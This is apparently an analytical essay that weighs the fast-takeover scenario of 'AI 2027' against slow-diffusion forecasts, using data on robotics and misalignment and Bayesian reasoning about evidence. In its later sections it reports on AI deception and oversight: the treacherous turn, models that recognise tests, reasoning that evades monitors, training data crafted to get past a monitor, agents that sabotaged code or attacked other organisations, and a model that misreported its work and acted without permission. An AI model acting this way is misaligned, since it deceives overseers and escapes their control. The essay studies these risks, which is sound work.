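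Slow productivity growth in 2027 would be only weak evidence against the fast forecast, because a takeoff inside one company could come before any large effect on the economy. If growth below 3% that year has a probability of 90% under the fast forecast and 98% under the slow one, seeing it would lower a reader's belief in the fast forecast only from 25% to 23%. Broad displacement of experienced workers by the end of 2028 might have a probability of 20% under the fast forecast and 2% under the slow one, in which case seeing it would raise that belief from 25% to 77%.

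## Robots and physical automation

An AI that could do every office job would still need people to build, carry and repair things. Fast-takeover forecasters think superhuman software could acquire its own factories and machines within about a year. Slow-diffusion forecasters think construction, materials and real-world trials would make this take years or decades. Nobody can test either forecast directly before superhuman AI exists, but researchers can measure how good robots are, how many factories make, and how much work they do without human supervision.

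### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

In both endings of the scenario, production reaches about a million new robots a month in 2028, roughly half a year after the first special economic zones. American factories build about a million cars a month, and Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate in the slowdown ending that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then and can buy the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. The planned million includes driverless vehicles and specialised factory equipment as well as humanoid robots.

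The paper estimates that this conversion, directed by superintelligence, would be about five times as fast as its Second World War precedent, which implies that the wartime conversion took two to three years. It also cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest datacentres in about a tenth of the usual time, but gives it little weight.

The new robot economy would at first depend on human mines for materials. It could also buy parts from the human economy, which would make early growth easier. The forecast is that the AIs will have found new mines and ways to process ore by the time existing supplies run short. That is a guess about technology nobody has invented, and the forecast acknowledges that all of this is hard to predict.

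### How much practice a robot needs

The slow-diffusion reply is mainly that AI needs real-world experience. Narayanan argues in the World Bank slides that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, and he gives self-driving cars, which took decades, as the example. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of that delay to the many unusual situations that arise on the road. Developers can't write down all of these in advance, and a car that meets a particular situation once every million miles has to drive many millions of miles to learn from it.

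Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that superhuman robot designers would still need real-world experiments, but think they would need far fewer than human experts do, partly because of excellent simulations. They also assume that by 2027 several technology companies, such as Tesla, will have produced large fleets of robots that supply data.

That assumption looks doubtful for American companies. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped at most a few hundred humanoids in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), while the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000. If an American company developed superintelligence at the end of 2027, most of the world's humanoids might be sending their data to Chinese companies.

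The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how much practice a robot needs for each new task, and the evidence on this is changing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist describes choosing household tasks that he thought would require a sense of touch, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. The robotics company Physical Intelligence got robots to do them using only cameras, but a person first had to steer the robot through each task hundreds of times so that a model could learn from the recordings. At that rate, people would have to demonstrate every new job in the same way.

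General language models might need much less. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and five practice episodes per task. The model then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, keeping only the notes and code it had written. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

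Astra fitted a part onto a moving cart every time after only five practice runs, which supports the fast side's view that a clever enough AI needs little physical experience. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 episodes, all of them together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Simulations also tend to be poor at reproducing what makes these chores hard, such as friction and soft cloth, so success in simulation may not carry over to a real kitchen.

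### Skill is rising fast from a low level

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one rating. It measures the leading system by its odds of outscoring π0, the best system of October 2024, on the same benchmark. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Two language models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, account for most of the jump, and both control robots better than their coding scores would predict. Playground thinks AI companies have begun training their models specifically for robots. The faster trend covers only three months, and Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in the subject.

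In one test with real robots, the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Counting failed attempts, each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of AI use. Playground projects that if the recent pace of improvement lasts another year, the model will finish nine in ten, at about 3 minutes and $12 each. The time and cost per finished task would fall only because fewer attempts fail, since a single attempt already takes about 3 minutes and costs about $12. That is $240 an hour, far more than a person would charge for the same work. So even a near-perfect success rate wouldn't make these robots economical unless the models also became much cheaper or faster.

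Hands remain a weak point for robots. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, but screwed in a bulb in only 36% and tied a bin bag in 44%. Two-armed robots with simple grippers succeeded in 74% to 90% of attempts at picking up objects, sorting tools and inserting parts. The weakness matters more in homes, which are full of objects made for hands, than in factories, which can arrange their work to suit a gripper.

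Performance also depends on how a model controls the robot. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to handle movement. *Robot-Use Agents* adds that slow thinking and internet delays leave long gaps between commands, but suggests that such limits can probably be overcome.

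### From 19,000 humanoids to a million a month

Most robots at work today are industrial ones, typically arms fixed in place that weld or move parts. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts more than 600,000 new installations in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number in use rose 9% to 5 million, a rate that would double it in eight years. China accounted for 54% of the world's installations in 2024, and IFR estimates that it installed about ten times as many robots as the United States in 2025.

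Humanoid production is tiny by comparison but is growing much faster. Makers shipped about 19,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from about 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode (2026). Chinese companies made more than 97% of them. The doubling time follows from those two figures:

doubling time = 12 months / log₂(19,100 / 5,100) = 6.3 months

Half-year shipments of 19,100 are about 3,200 a month. Reaching the scenario's million a month would require 314-fold growth, or 8.3 doublings. At 6.3 months per doubling, this would take a little over four years from spring 2026, the middle of the shipment period. The table shows how much the date depends on the doubling time.

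| Doubling time | Basis | A million humanoids a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 months | Growth needed to match the race ending | December 2028 |
| 6.3 months | Growth in the year to the first half of 2026 | August 2030 |
| 12.5 months | IDC's forecast of 95% a year | Late 2034 |
| 16 months | TechNode's projections for 2026 and 2030 | Early 2037 |

If present growth continued until August 2030, makers would have shipped about 9 million humanoids in total, equal to roughly 5% of the American workforce. At the same rate, the total would pass 100 million less than two years later. If the robot workforce grew this way, almost all of it would appear in the last few years, so small numbers in 2027 are weak evidence about how many robots there will be in 2032.

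Market forecasters expect growth to slow well before then. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects shipments of about 510,000 in 2030, and TechNode reports a similar projection. Both may be too low. TechNode's projection of 60,000 for all of 2026 implies that shipments will more than double from the first half of the year to the second, so it doesn't show a slowdown yet.

The supply of parts is a good reason to expect a bottleneck in robot production. The Unitree G1 has 29 joints, so making a million similar robots a month would require 29 million motorised joints. Factories installed about 50,000 industrial robots a month in 2025, which used about 300,000 joints at six per robot. Converting car plants would provide buildings, workers and some of the motors, but makers of precise gears and joints would have to increase output about a hundredfold. Chips and electricity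 could also run short.

The robot economy in *AI 2027* doubles in about a year. Humanoid shipments are already doubling faster than that, but they are weak evidence about how fast a whole economy could double, because today's makers buy their motors, metal and power from a vastly larger economy. The growth in shipments shows that production of one new product can expand very quickly from a small base.

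### Who is watching the robots

Humanoid robots that ship may not be put to work. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or producing training data, and about 19% were for service and guidance, such as in shops. If those shares hold for TechNode's total, at most about 4,000 were for all other uses, including factories. TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, which is consistent with Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes many entertainment robots.

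The most advanced factory trial so far used Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes the proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. One AI model tracked the job while another controlled the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the trial's length or the line's speed.

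Those details determine how much labour the robots save. If each attempt is one bracket and the line needs one a minute, a 4% failure rate means someone has to step in about every 25 minutes. At that rate, one person could perhaps look after several robots. With a 99.9% success rate, the interval would be almost 17 hours, and a factory could run a night shift with hardly anyone there.

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to fix the last few errors. In May 2025 FD's newsletter Robonomics put Waymo's driverless taxis at 250,000 rides a week, making them one of the few kinds of robot already working among the public on a large scale. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports that Waymo's cars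 correctly treated the dead signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked a remote team for confirmation. The requests came faster than the team could answer, and cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights on.

The failure was mostly one of supervision. If each car normally asks for help once an hour and each answer takes a minute, one person can look after 60 cars. If a blackout makes every car ask every five minutes, the same person can look after only five, and the company needs 12 times as many staff. The average rate of requests doesn't show how much the fleet depends on people when something unusual happens to every car at once.

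Proving that a robot is safe also takes time, however good its software is. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with reasonable confidence that it is safer than human drivers. At 250,000 rides a week and, say, five miles a ride, that would take almost four years. A fleet ten times as large would need less than five months, but regulators may not allow such a fleet before they have seen the evidence. Slow-diffusion forecasters have this kind of loop between use and improvement in mind. Like clinical trials, the loop would restrain a company far more than an AI trying to take over.

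### Why slow robots count against neither side

Both forecasts expect robots to be limited until 2028. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence comes first and then designs the robots. Even in the slowdown ending, robots first pass the "coffee test" (entering an unfamiliar house and making a cup of coffee) in May 2028, a month after superintelligence arrives. If robots still can't load a dishwasher at the end of 2027, that would be little evidence against a takeover. At most, small robot fleets would give a superintelligence less data and fewer machines to start with, which might delay the build-up by some months.

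Rapid progress in robotics would count against the slow-diffusion thesis only if the robots worked unsupervised. The thesis allows for rapid progress in capability, so higher benchmark scores wouldn't be enough, and neither would a million humanoids used mostly for dancing and data collection. It would count against the thesis if, by the end of 2028, robots ran most night shifts in thousands of ordinary warehouses and factories, with a person stepping in less than once a shift. The slow loop between use and improvement would then have taken about two years in one of the areas where Narayanan and Kapoor have most reason to expect decades. This wouldn't count against fast-takeover forecasts, since any later superintelligence could use the robots.

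The fast forecasts imply that if a company has superintelligence at the end of 2027 and is free to use it, robot production should be close to a million a month by the end of 2028. If production is still doubling only every six months or more slowly by then, that would be strong evidence against the claim that superhuman AI can quickly gain physical means. If superintelligence arrives later or not at all, this test can't be run by the end of 2028.

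A much weaker test may come sooner. The Robot Beat (2026), an AI-generated news briefing, reported in May that Tesla had stopped making two car models in Fremont, California, to make room for production of its Optimus humanoid robot. This is a smaller version of the factory conversion in *AI 2027*, with human managers and ordinary AI. If the line made tens of thousands of useful robots within a year, the scenario's half-year timeline would look less far-fetched. A slow start would be only weak evidence against the scenario, because it relies on managers far more capable than Tesla's.

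## Premises that cannot be tested until late

Robot output can't show how quickly a superhuman AI would gain physical means until somebody has built such an AI. Other premises of the takeover argument are also hard to test early. Some concern systems that don't exist yet. For others, the evidence exists but a company keeps it secret. And sometimes people act on a forecast, for example by slowing AI development, and so prevent the events that would have tested it.

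Four premises concern AI systems that don't exist yet, so researchers can test them only on weaker systems, which may not resemble the future ones. These premises are that a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win, that alignment methods fail on stronger models, that progress keeps accelerating after full automation, and that superhuman ability quickly yields decisive power.

### Good behaviour until the AI can win

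The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose aims conflict with its developers' has a reason to behave well while they can still retrain it or shut it down, because if it resisted openly, it would lose the chance to get what it wants. Once it is strong enough to win, that reason disappears. Agent-4 in *AI 2027* behaves this way. An improving safety record could therefore mean that AI has become safer or that it has become more careful to hide its aims.

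Researchers can practise finding hidden objectives by planting one in a model. Anthropic ran a blind auditing game in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it without knowing how the first team had trained the model. Because the first team knew the answer, it could grade the others. In later work, Anthropic tested a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. AI auditors with this tool were better at finding the root cause of a planted misalignment, and could find it without the model's training data.

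Planted aims may be unusually easy to find, though. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its internal activity, and that simple tools can identify the subject from that bias. An aim that developed over months of broad training might leave no such trace.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a more natural case, because nobody set out to make it misbehave. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, shortly before its planned release. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026), from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

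This is good evidence that training can fail to produce the behavior developers intended, but weak evidence for a treacherous turn, because an AI waiting for a chance to win would try not to lie in ways that its developer's routine tests could catch.

### What a clean result would show

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and an aligned model passes a test 95% of the time. A misaligned model passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, but if it does, it behaves like an aligned model and passes 95% of the time.

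| How often a misaligned model recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Belief in misalignment after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 2% | 64% |
| Half the time | 58% | 6% | 49% |
| Always | 95% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row the likelihood ratio is 1, so the test provides no evidence either way. A clean result is reassuring only to the extent that the model couldn't tell it was being tested, and current models often can. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on one measure of misaligned behaviour, but 8% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with noticing a test.

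Fixing a known fault raises a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, includes a deception test. A later model that does better on such a test may have become more honest, or it may have learned to avoid only the kinds of deception that OpenAI measures.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could in principle get round this, since a model that controls its answers may not control what its internal activity reveals. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's monitors already use tools that turn internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team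 had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith) explains as a move to solving practical problems directly.

The easier method, reading a model's written reasoning, may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In *AI 2027*, people can no longer follow the AI's plans when it stops reasoning in text. These findings suggest the same could happen less obviously, if models still write readable English but do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

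If a test in 2028 found no hidden aims, the result would therefore be strongest if the same tool had already found hidden aims in other models, including aims that nobody had planted. Even then, it would be evidence about the models of 2028 and would not show how a much stronger AI would behave once it could succeed at a takeover.

### Whether alignment methods fail on stronger models

The argument that alignment methods will fail starts from the problem that OpenBrain's graders face in *AI 2027*. When people can't check a model's work, training rewards whatever looks right to them. A method could therefore work on every model whose work people can check and fail on the first one whose work they can't.

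In *Asterisk*, both sides agreed that AI will remain misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss, and that alignment should not be the only line of defence. But the *AI 2027* forecasters expect the other defences to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to help manage AI's effects.

Some recent evidence counts against the premise. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes AI agents devising training methods and data to correct ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the failures and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

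The experiment's 4.7-fold gap in model size represents roughly a year of ordinary progress. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the larger model needs about 22 times the training compute. Effective compute grows 24-fold a year, with training compute growing fourfold and algorithms becoming six times as efficient. The step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in *AI 2027* is much larger, since it would take human researchers more than a century.

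Anthropic also cautions that the tests are only proxies for real misalignment, and that nobody checked whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks. The second caveat matters because Agent-4 acquires its aims through this kind of training.

Another proxy uses a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as a substitute for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is an example. The weakness of this proxy is that human researchers can check the strong model's answers to find out whether the supervision worked, which nobody could do reliably for a superhuman AI.

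GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side, since it was more capable than its predecessor but did worse on deception and on asking permission. One such result could be an accident of training. A fall in alignment scores over several successive generations, and at several companies, would be much stronger evidence for the premise.

In *AI 2027*, methods also fail because a misaligned AI helps train its successor. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested one part of this in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its real training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

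So data can pass a screen and still do harm, but the researchers deliberately made the game favour the attacker. Claude was following instructions, the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and a real saboteur might not get to practise. That makes a large difference. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a saboteur with a single attempt would almost certainly fail, while 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

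If Claude had failed, the result would have been hard to interpret, because a stronger model, or the same one with more attempts, might have succeeded. Repeating the game with each new model would be more useful. If monitors improved faster than the models trying to fool them, the number of attempts needed to succeed would rise with each generation. That would be evidence against the premise, at least for models below human level.

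### Whether faults appear while the stakes are low

Slow-diffusion forecasters can reply that society doesn't have to predict these faults, because gradual deployment will expose them. A company tries AI on small jobs, learns how it fails and gives it more responsibility only when the failures are under control. In Asterisk, both sides agreed that using AI helps people learn about its weaknesses.

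The events of summer 2026 support this reply. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, and that OpenAI responded by slowing development and strengthening its monitoring and containment. These faults caused damage or could have caused it, but people discovered them long before any AI could take over.

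Smaller faults can go unnoticed for longer. Qureshi summarises an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, whose research found that Claude rated the AI investment bubble less likely to burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. It took a controlled comparison to reveal this bias, and a user who asked only once would have no reason to suspect it.

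The fast side answers that gradual deployment works only if faults appear before they matter. An AI that would seize power only when it could win has no chance to do so while handling refunds. A million safe refunds would show that it rarely mishandles refunds, but would give almost no evidence about what it would do with control of a datacentre.

Deployment also might not be gradual. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous AI works inside one company, which gives the AI wide access within months, so customers never get the chance to find its faults. The slow-diffusion reply is much stronger if companies put each model through many months of low-stakes work before they let it do AI research. Outsiders could check whether companies do this by 2028 if companies disclosed how they use each model internally.

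A long record of faults appearing early would still show that models are often bad at hiding their faults and that companies respond when they find them. The record would be more convincing if faults kept appearing at low stakes even as models got better at recognising tests.

### Progress after full automation

The fast forecast holds only if, once AI does all the research, each improvement speeds up the search for the next one more than the harder remaining problems slow it down. This must continue long enough for AI to reach superintelligence.

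The table shows successive doublings in the efficiency of AI software, starting when people stop contributing. In every row, the first doubling takes three months, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Each doubling takes | Months for 2 doublings | Months for 5 | Months for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 5.4 | 10 | 13 |
| The same time | 6 | 15 | 30 |
| 20% more time than the last | 6.6 | 22 | 78 |

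After two doublings, the fastest and slowest cases differ by little more than a month, which would be hard to detect with measures as noisy as today's. After ten doublings, they differ by more than five years. So even someone with full access to an automated laboratory might not know for half a year whether progress was accelerating or slowing down.

The current speed-up at AI companies is the best early proxy for the effect of full automation, but it comes from people and AI working together, so it could underestimate or overestimate that effect. Full automation would remove the people, who are now a bottleneck, and could make the speed-up much larger. It could also leave computing power as the only bottleneck, in which case adding more automated researchers would achieve little.

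Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in about a year. But the model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, so it isn't evidence for that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the premise because they think strong AGI will have to develop through use in the world, not in a laboratory alone.

Narrow research loops that run without people would be a useful proxy. Researchers could have agents like those Chen and colleagues used work on one problem for months, and measure whether each further gain took more attempts. Steeply falling gains would be a reason to doubt a runaway process. But such agents improve another model against fixed tests and don't become better researchers themselves, so the experiment leaves out the feedback the premise depends on.

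### From superhuman ability to decisive power

Superhuman AI could gain power by breaking into computers, persuading people, designing weapons or making itself too useful to switch off. Forecasters who expect a takeover argue that an AI far better than people at planning would find some combination of these that works, and that millions of copies could carry it out quickly. Critics reply that a plan also needs physical means, and that other people and AIs would resist.

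Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they ran about 25 tabletop role-playing exercises before publishing *AI 2027*. These exercises can provide evidence of weak points, such as failing to warn a government in time. But people play the superhuman AI and decide whether its plans succeed, so the exercises mainly reveal what the players already believe. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their forecasting task to predicting a third world war, but say that theirs departs even further from past cases.

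Real attacks by AI agents are a better proxy for one part of the premise. The attacks on Hugging Face and others showed that agents could harm organisations that hadn't agreed to be tested, but not that an agent could keep what it gained while companies and governments tried to stop it. Rapid growth in robot production would also fall well short of showing lasting control, because an AI would need both its access and its robot production to survive a determined response.

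If no AI gains significant power by 2028, that would also be ambiguous evidence. Perhaps none could, or perhaps none was yet capable enough or had any reason to try. It is easier to observe how much power people give AI voluntarily. Both sides said in Asterisk that current AI should not have autonomous control of datacentres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. If companies and governments gave it such control anyway, an AI would need much less ability to take over than the scenario assumes.

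### Evidence that companies keep secret

Some evidence reaches outsiders late even though insiders already have it. METR's redacted findings on Anthropic's pace are one example, and evidence about misalignment is another. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic used the most capable model covered by the report only internally, so nobody outside the company could test it.

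*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of that section, based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not alter its conclusions.

The veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it. If a company can block critical reviews, published reviews will be more favourable on average than all the reviews written, and readers can't tell by how much. METR expects different terms for future work. If it gives up fewer rights to the company, a favourable review in 2027 will be stronger evidence than the same review in 2026.

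A company's decision not to publish a result can also be evidence. Suppose it would publish a reassuring result 90% of the time and a worrying one 30% of the time. Non-publication is then seven times as likely if the result is worrying (70%) as if it is reassuring (10%), which is enough to raise a reader's belief that the result is worrying from 25% to 70%. But if the company withholds most results for commercial reasons, whatever they show, non-publication is very weak evidence. A commitment to publish certain measurements on fixed dates would make both the results and any missing ones easier to interpret.

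GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much outside researchers depend on disclosure. OpenAI didn't confirm that it had shelved the model until the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Because the model was never released to the public, outside researchers can't examine what went wrong.

This obstacle is the easiest to remove. Both sides in Asterisk want companies to quickly publish information about capability trends, safety incidents and test results, partly because they agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Publication would let outsiders examine the best proxies for whether a future AI would turn on people in time to act on them, though it wouldn't settle the question.

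### When a slowdown removes the test

Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same update, they urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a SAR. If the pause happens, SAR won't arrive on time, and we won't be able to tell whether it would have arrived in 2027 without the pause.

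Several proposals could have this effect. In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI supports work on international approaches to deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Amodei's November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

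Some slowdowns make a forecast harder to test than others. If Amodei's rule applied once to each of the three steps between a superhuman coder and superintelligence in *AI 2027*, it would add 6 to 9 months. Forecasters could subtract that delay and still check the rest of the timetable. An indefinite pause would leave them no timetable to check. If a company merely says it has slowed down, outsiders can't tell how many months to subtract.

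The table shows what a reader who starts at 25% should conclude if SAR hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. It assumes that, without a slowdown, SAR had a 70% chance of arriving by then under the fast forecast and a 2% chance under the slow one. It also assumes that an effective slowdown rules out SAR by then under both forecasts.

| Was there an effective slowdown? | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast forecast |
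|---|---|---|
| No | 0.31 | 9% |
| Perhaps, with a 50% chance | 0.66 | 18% |
| Yes | 1 | 25% |

A deliberate slowdown in AI research would protect the fast forecast from refutation, but it wouldn't confirm it. A calm period afterward wouldn't confirm the slow-diffusion forecast either, because the limit would have come from a decision about research, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption would be slow even without one.

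People will also disagree about what counts as evidence for each forecast. Zeff describes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as a sign that misbehaving agents could hold back the industry's progress. A slow-diffusion forecaster could call the shelving an ordinary speed limit that safety imposes on any technology, while a fast-takeover forecaster could call it a deliberate slowdown. For forecasts of automated research, the important fact is whether staff could still use the model, because cancelling a public release doesn't delay a takeoff if the model continues to do research inside the company.

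Forecasters could prevent much of this argument by defining a substantial slowdown before one happens. They might count a slowdown as substantial only if it delays the internal use of new models by at least three months at companies that together hold most of the leading developers' computing power. They could also publish a second forecast that includes the chance of a slowdown. That forecast would remain testable whatever governments and companies did.

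A long pause would also make it easier to test Narayanan's claim that today's models could transform the economy without improving further. If capability barely changed, any further growth in AI's effects would have to come from people learning to use the models they already had.

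## What each side said would change its mind, and how it has revised

When Asterisk published the joint essay in November 2025, a reader asked in the comments what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The signatories had promised to keep working on measures that could tell the two futures apart. Since then, the *AI 2027* forecasters have moved their dates several times and explained why. Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates, so the best guide to what would change their minds is a set of conditions Narayanan accepted in an April 2025 interview.

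### Four revisions in nineteen months

The forecasters have given dates for different milestones at different times. They expect an Automated Coder (AC) first, then a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), then Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is close to strong AGI. The table gives their median dates.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
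| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |
| Early 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | – |

The forecasters said that their dates moved later during 2025 because of events and because they had improved their model.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) about a year and a half earlier. METR's revised measurements showed time horizons growing faster than before, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an AC needs from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four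 months per doubling, so his impression of one model accounts for roughly a third of the change in his date.

The August update hardly moved the dates but changed the assumptions behind them. The AI Futures Project admitted that its supplementary material had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. From then on, it gave every date on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The new forecasts are clearer as a result, but hard to compare with the old ones.

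In the new update, published in November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors all expected SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR even odds of arriving before 2029, so his date moved by perhaps a year, less than it had in April. Lifland's moved much further, since in April he had expected an AC, an easier milestone, in mid-2030. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even in their most aggressive August model, the chance of that had been below 4%.

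Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster who keeps revising in the same direction could have revised sooner. But the last three revisions all moved the dates earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many people's November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their own acceleration.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

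In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and concluded that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They got this figure by averaging over categories of prediction. The mean over individual predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered these worse indicators. Their preliminary July figure was 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

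| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China merges its AI projects and puts computing power first | Mid-2026 | Probably hasn't happened |
| Public attention to AI | Rises | Flat in the survey the forecasters had chosen |

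The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the scenario came out, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated progress, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the best score was 81%. The scenario's forecasters call their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, but they wonder whether they picked a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year earlier.

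The original time-horizon graph contained a mistake, so the forecast's grade depends on which curve is used. The 80% horizons grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the curve the forecasters displayed, which is a clear miss. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central model run that the forecasters had meant to draw, which makes the prediction almost perfect.

A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and datacentre construction. Uplift, which is much closer to what the scenario is about, had reached only 17% of the predicted level by the forecasters' own estimate. A reply there defending the forecasters pointed out that revenue, which was at 80% of the prediction when they graded it, had since exceeded the prediction. Uplift scored low mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when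 the scenario began. That is still a miss, because they had overestimated how far along the process was.

The higher grade in August also needs some caution. By then the AI Futures Project had stopped counting its late-2025 predictions about computing power and its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which would include the SWE-bench miss. Removing a bad miss raises the average even if progress hasn't sped up, though there are good reasons to retire old predictions.

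In February, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was far behind the scenario. In November, they calculated that it was five months ahead. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the newer one covers only Anthropic. Even so, either AI became far more useful to researchers within nine months, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

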